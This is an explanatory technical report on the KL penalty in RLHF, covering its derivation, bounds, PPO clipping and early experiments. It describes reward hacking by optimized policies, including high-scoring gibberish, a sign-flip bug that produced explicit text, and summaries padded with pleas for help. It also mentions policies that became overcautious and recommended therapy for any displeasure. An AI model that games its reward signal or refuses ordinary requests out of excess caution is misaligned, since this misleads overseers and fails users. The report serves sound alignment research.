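# Why RLHF penalizes KL divergence: three competing justifications

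## What the KL penalty does and the reasons first given for it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give responses that people prefer. People compare responses, a separate neural network is trained to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to write responses that this network scores highly. Most versions of RLHF subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the model moves further from a frozen copy of itself, usually one made just before this last stage of training. The penalty measures how far the model has moved using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as the most popular form of regularization, present in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

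Anyone who runs RLHF has to choose a weight for the KL penalty. The right weight depends on what the penalty is for, which researchers have explained in different ways while using the same formula.

### From comparisons to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy, written π(y|x).

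RLHF usually changes the policy in three steps, the ones that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lays out for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Developers start from a model that has learned to predict text from a large corpus, and fine-tune it on good example responses (supervised fine-tuning). They then collect comparisons: the model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a human labeler picks the best. From these choices they train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number r(x,y). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual assumption that links this number to the labelers' behaviour, the Bradley–Terry model:

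P(labeler prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A lead of one point means that labelers prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary.

In the last step, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often PPO (proximal policy optimization), makes the higher-scoring responses more probable. Human judgment enters this step only through the reward model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an early OpenAI paper on the method, used at most 60,000 labeled samples to train the reward model and 2 million sampled responses to train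 the policy. The score is therefore a proxy reward, a substitute for the true reward, which is the quality people want and which nobody measures during training.

### The penalized objective

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and that the supervised model gives them probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. This frozen model is the reference policy, π_ref. The KL divergence of a new policy π from it is

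KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

that is, the average of the log-ratio of the two probabilities over responses that the new policy produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The divergence is also much larger when a policy favours a rare response than when it drops one. A policy that always produces C has a divergence of log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. A policy that never produces C, and splits its 5% between A and B in proportion to their reference probabilities, has a divergence of log(1/0.95), or 0.05 nats. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, any policy that sometimes produces it has infinite divergence.

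The penalized objective is the expected reward minus the divergence times a coefficient β:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where the expectation runs over the policy's own responses, and training averages the whole over prompts. One can read β as a price, in points of reward per nat. Since the divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, the penalty can also go inside the reward. Ziegler and colleagues give each response the modified reward

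R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

and then run ordinary reinforcement learning on R. They held β constant in some experiments and in others let a controller adjust it toward a target divergence.

Most code applies the penalty token by token. This works because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio is also a sum over tokens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common arrangement, where the reward model's score is given at the end of the response and the penalty is applied to every token. When later rewards count as much as earlier ones, as they did in the early OpenAI papers, the token rewards add up exactly to R(x,y).

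Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of OpenAI's 2019 code, gives a numerical example. The prompt is "usually" and the response is the three tokens ", he would". Their log-probabilities are −3.32, −5.00 and −3.87 under the reference policy, the small GPT-2 model, and −3.65, −5.04 and −3.23 under the new policy after one update, so the log-ratios are −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64. With the code's starting coefficient of 0.15 and a reward-model score of 0.4, the token rewards are +0.050, +0.006 and 0.4 − 0.095 = 0.305. (Hugging Face prints the penalty with a plus sign, where the formula requires a minus.) The first two tokens have become less likely, so the penalty term gives them a small bonus. This can happen because a single sample can have a negative log-ratio, even though the KL divergence, the average over all samples, is never negative.

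Implementations differ in where they apply the penalty. In *OR Else*, Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) include it in the token rewards for their PPO runs and directly in the training objective for their GRPO runs. GRPO is a variant of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

### The policy that maximizes it

The penalized objective has an exact solution for any reward and any β above zero. Drop the prompt from the notation, and define

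q(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log[q(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · log Z

Put this expression for r into the objective. The π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖q)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals q, so q is the unique optimum. Lambert and Rafailov et al. both give this derivation, and Ziegler et al. stated the result earlier, in 2019. In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert calls q the "reward-tilted reference". This report shortens that to the tilted distribution, which is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

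If responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, labelers would prefer C to A 95% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. The tilted distribution depends on β as follows.

| β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 3) | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.671 | 0.265 | 0.065 | 0.46 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.591 | 0.294 | 0.115 | 0.64 | 0.043 |
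| 1 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.421 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 | 3.00 | 3.0 |

The reward has little effect on the policy at β = 10 and almost entirely determines it at β = 0.1. Under the reference policy, A is 14 times as likely as C. At β = 1, the reward multiplies the odds of C over A by e³, about 20, so C becomes 1.4 times as likely as A.

As β decreases, B's probability first rises and then falls almost to zero, even though its reward is above the reference average. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β · log Z. That threshold is 0.87 at β = 1, just below B's reward, and 2.70 at β = 0.1, far above it. With a small coefficient, a good response loses probability to the best one, and the policy concentrates on a few high-reward responses, which is called distribution collapse.

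Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, because the constant cancels in Z, but multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Whether a coefficient of 0.1 is large or small therefore depends on the scale of the reward, which matters when comparing papers. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses, which gives their coefficients a definite meaning. Many other papers fix the scale differently or leave it alone.

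The divergence in the example cannot exceed 3.0 nats because the rarest response has a probability of one in twenty. Real responses are far less probable. The three tokens ", he would" have a joint log-probability of −12.2 under GPT-2 after "usually", so a policy that always produced them there would diverge from the reference by 12.2 nats on those three tokens alone.

This algebra holds under all three rationales, but it doesn't determine which row of the table a developer should want. If labelers really would prefer C by that much, the bottom row looks best. If the score of 3 is a mistake by the reward model, setting β = 10 does the least damage.

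### A fixed anchor and a moving one

PPO involves a second comparison between policies, which readers often confuse with the KL penalty. In each round of training, a copy of the current policy, called the sampling policy, generates a batch of responses. The algorithm then updates the policy several times on that batch. It clips the ratio between the new policy's token probabilities and the sampling policy's, which removes the incentive to move much further from the sampling policy on the same batch. The updated policy then generates the next batch and becomes the new sampling policy.

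The reference policy stays fixed during training. Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments used 2 million responses in batches of 1,024, and the sampling policy changed after each batch, so there were nearly 2,000 successive sampling policies and one reference policy.

The three-response example shows how much the fixed reference matters. Suppose a developer instead penalizes divergence from the previous round's policy in every round, with a coefficient of 10. The first round gives the β = 10 row of the table. The second starts from that row and tilts it again by the same factor. The factors multiply, so after ten rounds the policy is exactly the β = 1 row, and after a hundred it is the β = 0.1 row, with C at almost 1. No single round moves the policy by more than about 0.01 nats. With a fixed reference and the same coefficient, all hundred rounds would end at the β = 10 row, so the coefficient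 would determine where the policy ends up rather than only how fast it changes.

Several papers distinguish between divergence from the fixed initial policy and divergence from a recent policy, which moves during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that PPO implicitly penalizes divergence from a recent policy, "not the initial policy", and that this controls how fast the policy changes. It adds that the implicit penalty also makes the policy diverge from the initial one much more slowly, so the two kinds of divergence are not independent. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, write that the fixed policy serves to prevent reward hacking (high scores for poor responses) and the moving one to keep updates stable. Rane and colleagues likewise write that the two policies serve different purposes.

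Other texts conflate staying close to the reference policy with staying close to the sampling policy. Hugging Face says the controller in the 2019 code tracks divergence from the "previous policy", although Ziegler and colleagues' formula measures it from the fixed language model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes the reference distribution as both "a language prior and a trust region". In the stricter sense, a trust region is the set of policies close enough to the sampling policy for an update computed from that policy's responses to be reliable. Part of the confusion arises because the sampling policy and the reference policy are normally the same model on the first batch.

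### What the early papers said it was for

The penalty is older than RLHF on large language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while staying close to a prior policy. They trained one network to generate melodies and another to generate molecules, first on data and then by reinforcement learning. The reward for melodies was a set of hand-written rules from music theory, which could not capture everything that makes a melody good. *Sequence Tutor* says that hand-made rewards often "cannot be fully trusted", and that the data is also flawed. The penalty let the reward and the data make up for some of each other's faults.

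They also noticed something that the penalty brings along. Minus the KL divergence splits into two parts:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π_ref(y)] + H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The other part rewards responses to which the reference policy assigns high probability. Jaques and colleagues compared the full penalty with a simpler method that used only the log π_ref part, and observed that the optimal policy without the entropy term is deterministic. In the three-response example, that method would always produce A when β is above about 1.14 and always C when it is below. With the entropy term, the shift is gradual, as the table shows.

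In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) gave a separate reason for each part of the penalty. They trained chatbots on a fixed set of past conversations, without letting them try new replies during training. The log π_ref term kept the chatbots to realistic replies that were likely to appear in the stored data. This mattered because estimates of a reply's value are noisy where data is sparse, so an algorithm that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick an overestimate. They included the entropy term because dialogue models tend to collapse into a few dull, repeated replies.

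Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to GPT-2 and to rewards learned from human comparisons, and they gave three purposes for it. It acts as an entropy bonus. It keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. It was also part of the task definition in two of their tasks, which asked for positive or vividly descriptive continuations of a story. Labelers judged the style of these continuations, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

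They also trained the policy without the penalty, using only a sentiment classifier's score as the reward. It reached a mean score that corresponds to 99.97% positive, but its output was gibberish along the lines of "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", the same string for different prompts. When they replaced the KL penalty with a plain entropy bonus, the output became more varied and scored as well, but it was still gibberish. So for this task the entropy part of the penalty is not enough, and the policy must also be pulled toward text to which the reference policy assigns high probability. The experiment cannot separate the other two purposes, because gibberish that scores as happy is both a failure of the reward model outside its range and a failure to write a coherent story.

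An accident in the same project supports the same conclusion. A bug reversed the sign of the reward while training still pulled the policy toward natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. The researchers found it remarkable that the output was fluent. The penalty had kept the text readable but had not improved its content.

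In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) kept two of the purposes. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus that encourages exploration and deters collapse to a single mode, and it stops the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model saw in training. They presumably left out coherence because Ziegler and colleagues had claimed it only for the style tasks, whereas they worked on summaries, where labelers judged the quality of the whole text. These two reasons became the usual ones. Rafailov and colleagues repeated them almost unchanged three years later, saying that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and keeps its responses diverse.

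Besides the worry about the reward model, two other reasons are now given for the penalty, and both came from later writing rather than these papers. One is that the fixed reference slows the policy down, but Sequence Tutor contrasts its fixed prior with earlier methods that used the previous iteration's policy for cautious updates. The other is that the tilted distribution is the answer to a problem of inference, though Jaques and colleagues had already called the pre-trained model a prior.

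The first justification is that the penalty keeps the policy's responses close to those on which the reward model learned to predict human judgment, so that a high score remains evidence of a good response. The second is that the penalty limits how fast the policy changes, which protects training from large steps based on unreliable estimates. The third, which *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) credits to work by Korbak and colleagues in 2022, is Bayesian. In this view, the reference policy is a prior belief about good responses and the reward is evidence, so the tilted distribution is the posterior and training approximates it.

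## First rationale: keeping outputs where the reward model is reliable

A reward model predicts human judgment best on responses like the ones people compared to train it. In the simplest version of their method, Ziegler and colleagues sampled all of those responses from the reference policy and then started reinforcement learning from the same model. At the first update, the reward model therefore scores the kind of text it was trained on. Every later update changes the policy's outputs, and Ziegler and colleagues warned that a policy very different from the reference would cause "a large distributional shift" for the reward model.

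### Why optimization makes the errors worse

In RLHF, training itself causes a distribution shift, and it pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model scores too highly. Most distribution shifts have an outside cause, as when a hospital buys a new scanner that produces images unlike those its image classifier was trained on.

Let r* be the true reward and r̂ the reward model's score. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) defines the reward model's error as e = r̂ − r*, which is positive when the score is too high. The tilted distribution multiplies each reference probability by exp(r̂/β), which equals exp(r*/β) · exp(e/β), so one point of error raises a response's probability as much as one point of true reward.

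One can also work out how fast the averages move. Treat 1/β as the strength of optimization and differentiate the averages under the tilted distribution:

rate of change of E[e] = Cov(e, r̂) = Var(e) + Cov(e, r*)

rate of change of E[r*] = Cov(r*, r̂)

The covariances are taken over the policy's current responses. A variance is never negative, so the average error grows with optimization unless the reward model tends to underrate good responses by enough to offset the variance. The true reward grows only while scores and quality are positively correlated among these responses. Developers can check that correlation on their comparison data before training, but it may not hold for the responses the policy writes later.

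*From Approximation to Emergence* gives answer length as an example. Annotators often prefer detailed answers because terse ones leave out important qualifications, so length correlates with quality in the comparison data, and a reward model may learn that length predicts quality. Optimization can then lead the policy to write needlessly long answers, which score well but are less useful.

More data of the same kind may not solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly, whatever its parameters. The best fit then depends on which responses are in the training data. Even with unlimited comparisons from the starting policy, the best reward model for that policy may not be the best for a later one, and training may never reach the policy people would like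 most.

The policy should stay near the comparison data because the reward model is more reliable there. The case for measuring nearness with KL divergence is that it limits how heavily the policy can rely on behaviour that is rare in the reference policy. Suppose a policy always uses some trick that the reward model overrates, and the reference policy uses it with probability p. The policy's divergence from the reference is then at least log(1/p), however much it varies the rest of its text. A policy with a divergence of 3 nats can therefore always use a trick only if it appears in at least 5% of reference responses, and labelers who compare thousands of those responses will have judged it many times. At 10 nats, the trick can be as rare as one response in 22,000, and labelers may never have seen it. The developer can apply this limit without knowing what the trick is or whether one exists.

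### The three responses with a true reward

In the three-response example, the reference policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. Suppose the reward model is wrong about C, the response that appeared least in its training data, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. A policy's expected true reward is then its probability of writing B.

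| β | Expected score | Expected true reward | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.265 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.294 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 0.285 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | almost 0 | 3.00 |

As β falls from 10 to 3, the score and the true reward both rise. Between 3 and 1, the score more than doubles while the true reward falls slightly. At 0.1, the score is at its maximum and the true reward has fallen to zero. During training, a developer sees only the score, which improves in every row.

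The best coefficient is about 1.54, which gives B a probability of 0.313. At that point the policy's average score equals B's score of 1. With a smaller coefficient, B scores below average, so it loses probability to C. The covariance above, between scores and true rewards, is positive when β is greater than 1.54 and negative when it is smaller.

### How much the error can grow

A standard inequality turns this argument into a guarantee. Suppose that the reward model's error is never larger than M in either direction. The change in average error between the two policies is

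E_π[e] − E_ref[e] = Σ_y (π(y) − π_ref(y)) · e(y)

and its size is at most M · Σ_y |π(y) − π_ref(y)|. Pinsker's inequality, a result from information theory, states that this sum of absolute differences is at most √(2·KL(π‖π_ref)). Therefore

|E_π[e] − E_ref[e]| ≤ M · √(2·KL(π‖π_ref))

An error that is the same for every response cancels out of the difference, so M can be half the gap between the largest and smallest errors. In the example the errors are 0, 0 and 3, so M is 1.5. At β = 3 the average error rises by 0.19, and the bound is 0.44. At β = 1 it rises by 1.11, and the bound is 1.75.

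The bound is useful only below a divergence of 2 nats. At 2 nats it reaches 2M, and the average error can never differ by more than that between any two policies, because it lies between −M and M. The two final summarization policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained were 14 and 18 nats from their references, so the bound gives no protection to runs like theirs. It also assumes that the error has a maximum size, which would not be true of a reward model with rare but enormous errors.

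Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence (√KL) for much of training. They argued that this happens because a small change to the policy changes the average reward in proportion to the size of the change, but the divergence in proportion to the square of that size. They also speculated that the linear relationship between reward and √KL might be an upper limit on the reward available at a given divergence.

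For the tilted distribution, the gain in score close to the reference policy is about σ · √(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores over reference responses. Subtracting the bound leaves a guaranteed gain in true reward of about (σ − M) · √(2·KL), which is positive only if the spread of scores exceeds the largest error. In the example, σ is 0.73 and M is 1.5, so the bound guarantees no improvement, although the true reward does improve at first. The bound covers the worst case, where the policy moves probability from the most underrated responses to the most overrated ones. Real training is usually less harmful than this, so the argument supports limiting the divergence better than it supports any particular limit.

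### Early evidence

The early experiments established that the problem is real. Ziegler and colleagues' run without a penalty, which ended in high-scoring gibberish, is the most vivid case, but others are more direct. The sentiment classifier that scored the run was trained on Amazon reviews and never on the reference policy's responses. The policy was continuing passages from novels, so even its starting text was unlike the classifier's training data. The run shows that a neural network can be almost certain about text unlike anything it was trained on.

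Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies with different KL coefficients against an early version of their reward model, which had learned from human comparisons. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human ratings fell behind the reward model's predictions and then declined, until the summaries it scored higher were worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* later measured the same rise and fall more systematically.

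The most heavily optimized policy had a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the reference policy. Its summary of a post about a broken refrigerator begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of unrelated posts repeat the same phrases, and most end with a plea for help. In a separate test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. A later reward model of the same size scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time. Optimization may have amplified a modest bias like this one until most summaries ended with a plea for help.

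Bai and colleagues looked for the same effect without collecting more human judgments. They split their comparisons in half, trained one preference model (their name for a reward model) on each half, trained policies against the first model, and scored the results with the second. The two models agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, which suggests that the policy had begun to fit errors specific to the first model's half of the data. Larger preference models were more robust. These runs show roughly what happens without a KL penalty, because the one used was so weak that Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary.

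This test probably understates the problem. Both halves came from the same pool of conversations, so both models could make the same mistake on a response unlike anything in the pool, and Bai and colleagues warn about such correlated failures. One of their examples shows how this could happen. They wrote a polished but subtly false answer to a question about US elections, and their preference models scored it much higher than an honest admission of not knowing. They had trained those models only on text written by language models, and they suspect that the human-written answer was outside the training distribution.

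Other results suggest that the reliable range extends beyond text similar to the reference policy's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues tried their larger Reddit-trained reward model on summaries of news articles, and it agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, about as often as labelers agreed with each other. Bai and colleagues collected almost all of their comparisons from a model with 52 billion parameters, but policies more than fifty times smaller also improved when trained on reward-model scores derived from those comparisons. Both cases involve large shifts in the kind of text, but nobody had optimized the news summaries to score well with Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, which may be why it remained accurate on them.

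A reward model can remain reliable even on optimized responses. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model agreed with labelers on 70% of pairs of summaries from their large supervised model and 62% of pairs from their final RL policy. Agreement between labelers fell at least as much, from 71% to 60%, so the second set of comparisons was probably harder for everyone. The final policy was 14 nats from its reference, seven times the distance at which the Pinsker bound stops being useful.

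### Errors the penalty leaves alone

The bound and the covariance argument both concern how the error grows during training. Neither helps if the reward model is already wrong about ordinary responses. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarization policies that learned mostly to copy sentences from the source text, and the labelers liked the results. The researchers suspected that some labelers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model had accurately learned the labelers' shortcut, and keeping the policy near the reference would not have fixed the problem.

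The penalty also has no effect on which prompts the model receives. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* separates a shift in prompts from a shift in the policy's responses, and the KL divergence measures only the shift in responses. The shift in prompts can matter a great deal. When Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers rate successive versions of a policy, their preference model predicted considerably larger gains than the crowdworkers reported. Much of the gap came from differences between the conversations used in training and those the crowdworkers had.

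*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a broader objection. It calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", because training still maximizes a flawed reward, only over a smaller set of policies, and recommends improving the reward signal instead. Defenders of the rationale can accept most of this. A better reward model is preferable when one knows how to get it, but a hedge is useful because it doesn't require knowing where the errors are. Both the objection and the rationale imply that the penalty should matter less as reward models improve.

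### What follows for the coefficient

The Pinsker bound gives a rough formula. The true reward rises by at least the gain in score minus M·√(2·KL). For any β above zero, M·√(2·KL) is at most β·KL + M²/(2β), so

gain in true reward ≥ gain in score − β·KL − M²/(2β)

The first two terms on the right are the gain in the penalized objective, and the last does not depend on the policy. Maximizing the penalized objective therefore maximizes a guaranteed minimum for the true reward. The guarantee is tightest when β = M/√(2·KL). At a given divergence, this β is proportional to the largest error. Because the guarantee is so cautious, that proportionality is more useful than the exact value of β.

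The example shows the same tendency without the bound. Suppose better training data gradually lowers the reward model's score for C, whose true reward is 0, while the other scores stay the same.

| Score for C | Best β | KL at that β (nats) | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.54 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| below 1 | as small as possible | approaches 1.39 | approaches 1 |

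As the reward model's error shrinks, the best coefficient falls and the policy can safely move further from the reference. The penalty can lose its purpose before the reward model becomes exact. Once C scores below B, the best response is also the highest-scoring one, and any penalty only limits how far the policy moves toward it.

New comparisons, collected as the policy changes, should also permit more divergence because they extend the range where the reward model is reliable. Ziegler and colleagues tested the value of such comparisons by sending the current policy's responses to labelers and retraining the reward model 19 times during a run. On Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's responses. On the simpler style tasks, the new comparisons made no difference. Bai and colleagues controlled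 for the amount of data. They trained one policy's preference model on about 44,000 comparisons from their base dataset, and the other's on an equally large mixture that included responses from newer, optimized policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

Neither experiment varied the KL coefficient, so they support the premise that fresh comparisons make the reward model more useful but don't test how much further the policy can then move. Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward models on a dataset that included about 12,000 comparisons involving policies already optimized against an earlier reward model. After that, the supervised model, from which the penalty measures distance, is no longer at the centre of the range where the reward model is reliable. If reliability is the penalty's only purpose, it should measure distance from the whole set of policies whose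 responses people have compared.

The rationale also suggests using different coefficients for different kinds of prompt. In an early version of Bai and colleagues' project, the policies' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range covered by the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within it. The policies had become so cautious that they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A single coefficient large enough to prevent this would also have limited gains in helpfulness, where the reward model was still reliable. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

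If the reward were exact, there would be no error to limit, and the best KL coefficient under this rationale would be zero. Rewards from a program that checks the output are closer to exact than learned rewards, and developers have trained large models on them without a KL penalty.

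## Second rationale: limiting how far each update moves the policy

Even with an exact reward, training can make a policy worse. The algorithm uses a batch of responses generated by the sampling policy to estimate how the policy should change, and these estimates hold only for policies that would generate similar responses. The second rationale for the KL penalty is that it keeps each update small enough for the estimates to hold.

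### Why estimates hold only nearby

Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO assign each token an advantage, which is how much better the response turned out than expected at that point. To predict the effect of a change to the policy, the algorithm multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its probability under the sampling policy, then adds up the results. This sum, called the surrogate objective, includes each token's change separately, as if the rest of the response would stay as the sampling policy generated it.

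Suppose a response has two places where the model can apologize. One apology earns a reward of 1, none earns 0, and two earn −1. The sampling policy apologizes at each place 10% of the time, independently, so only 1% of its responses contain two apologies. In a batch of these responses, apologizing therefore appears to increase the reward.

| Chance of an apology at each place | Reward predicted from the batch | Actual expected reward |
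|---|---|---|
| 10% (sampling policy) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 33% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 1.43 | −1.00 |

The prediction is nearly right for a small step, but for a large one it exceeds the highest possible reward. The reward is exact here, so the error comes from ignoring how the two changes interact.

An exact correction would weight each whole response by the product of its token ratios. But if every token in a 1,000-token response becomes 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000, and a few such responses would outweigh the rest of the batch. Algorithms therefore use the token-by-token surrogate and limit the size of the step.

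### The TRPO guarantee

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how large a step can be. They noted that the surrogate has the same value and slope as the true expected reward at the sampling policy, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. They then proved a lower bound for steps of any size:

expected reward of π_new ≥ surrogate(π_new) − C · KL_max(π_old‖π_new), where C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)²

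Here π_old is the sampling policy, A_max is the largest advantage in absolute value, and KL_max is the largest divergence in any single state. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. The bound equals the true reward when the policy doesn't change, so maximizing the bound at each update never makes the policy worse.

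With γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, the constant C is 39,600. Schulman and colleagues observed that using C as the penalty coefficient would make steps very small, so TRPO limits the average divergence of each update instead of penalizing it.

With γ = 1, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. That is the usual setting for language models, including in the early OpenAI papers. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the bound with one for responses of at most T tokens and no discounting:

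change in expected reward ≥ change in surrogate − 2R_max · T(T − 1) · TV_max²

R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. TV_max is the largest TV in any state. In the apology example, T is 2 and R_max is 1, so the last term is four times the square of the change in probability. If the probability rises from 10% to 20%, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.14, the bound guarantees 0.10, and the actual gain is 0.11.

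The guarantee is much weaker for long responses. At 1,000 tokens, keeping the last term below 0.1 requires every token distribution to shift by no more than about 0.02 percentage points. Qi and colleagues also prove a bound that uses the average shift and is tighter for long responses. This bound can limit a loss, but it cannot guarantee a gain because the term it subtracts is always at least twice the gain in the surrogate. As with the Pinsker bound for reward-model error, the theory supports having a limit but does little to determine what it should be.

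### How PPO limits the step

TRPO needs expensive second-order calculations. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), two simpler methods replace them. The better known is clipping. Write ρ for the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and A for its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where clip moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end, and ε is typically 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, the objective rewards increases up to 0.12 and nothing beyond that. With a negative advantage, it rewards decreases down to 0.08. If the token has moved in the wrong direction, the objective still pushes it back.

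The other method subtracts β·KL(π_old‖π_new) from the surrogate and adjusts β after every update. β doubles if the divergence was more than 1.5 times a target and halves if it was less than the target divided by 1.5. Schulman and colleagues argued against fixing β because one value rarely suits different problems, or even different stages of the same problem.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared the methods on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without any limit, the average score was −0.39, worse than acting at random. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, and the best adaptive penalty scored 0.74. Fixed penalties scored between 0.62 and 0.72 with coefficients ranging from 0.3 to 10, so the strength of the limit mattered much less than having one.

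Colletti and Holzinger (2026) showed in *KLip-PPO* that a KL penalty between successive policies can exactly reproduce the gradient of the clipped objective. The penalty needs a separate coefficient for each sample, and this coefficient jumps at the edge of the clipping range. The clipped and KL-penalized versions gave indistinguishable training curves on five robotics benchmarks.

### The case for reading the RLHF penalty this way

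If clipping is effectively a KL penalty, then RLHF with PPO has two KL penalties, one discouraging movement away from the sampling policy and the other discouraging movement away from the reference. In a short run, the sampling policy stays close to the reference, so the two penalties have similar effects. Ziegler and colleagues' controller, which adjusts β to keep the divergence near a target, also closely resembles PPO's adaptive penalty.

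Jacob Hilton, a co-author of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, argues that developers can remove the KL term from the reward if they tune PPO appropriately, because PPO's implicit local penalty already controls how fast the policy changes. The argument is about training that optimizes the policy only a little. There, Hilton expects that any reasonable method will work if it raises the reward while controlling how much the policy changes.

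Limiting each update is also particularly important for language models. Qi and colleagues point out that most systems use one program to generate responses and another to compute updates, and that the two give slightly different token probabilities even with identical parameters. Developers also split each batch into several updates, so the later updates use responses written by an earlier version of the policy. Both problems would arise even if the reward were perfectly accurate.

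Slow change has a further advantage when developers retrain the reward model during the run, as Ziegler and colleagues did. The policy needs to stay in the range where the current reward model is reliable until labelers have supplied the comparisons for training the next one. This argument combines the first two rationales, because it aims to keep the reward model reliable but requires only a limit on how fast the policy changes.

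### A limit that moves and a reference that stays

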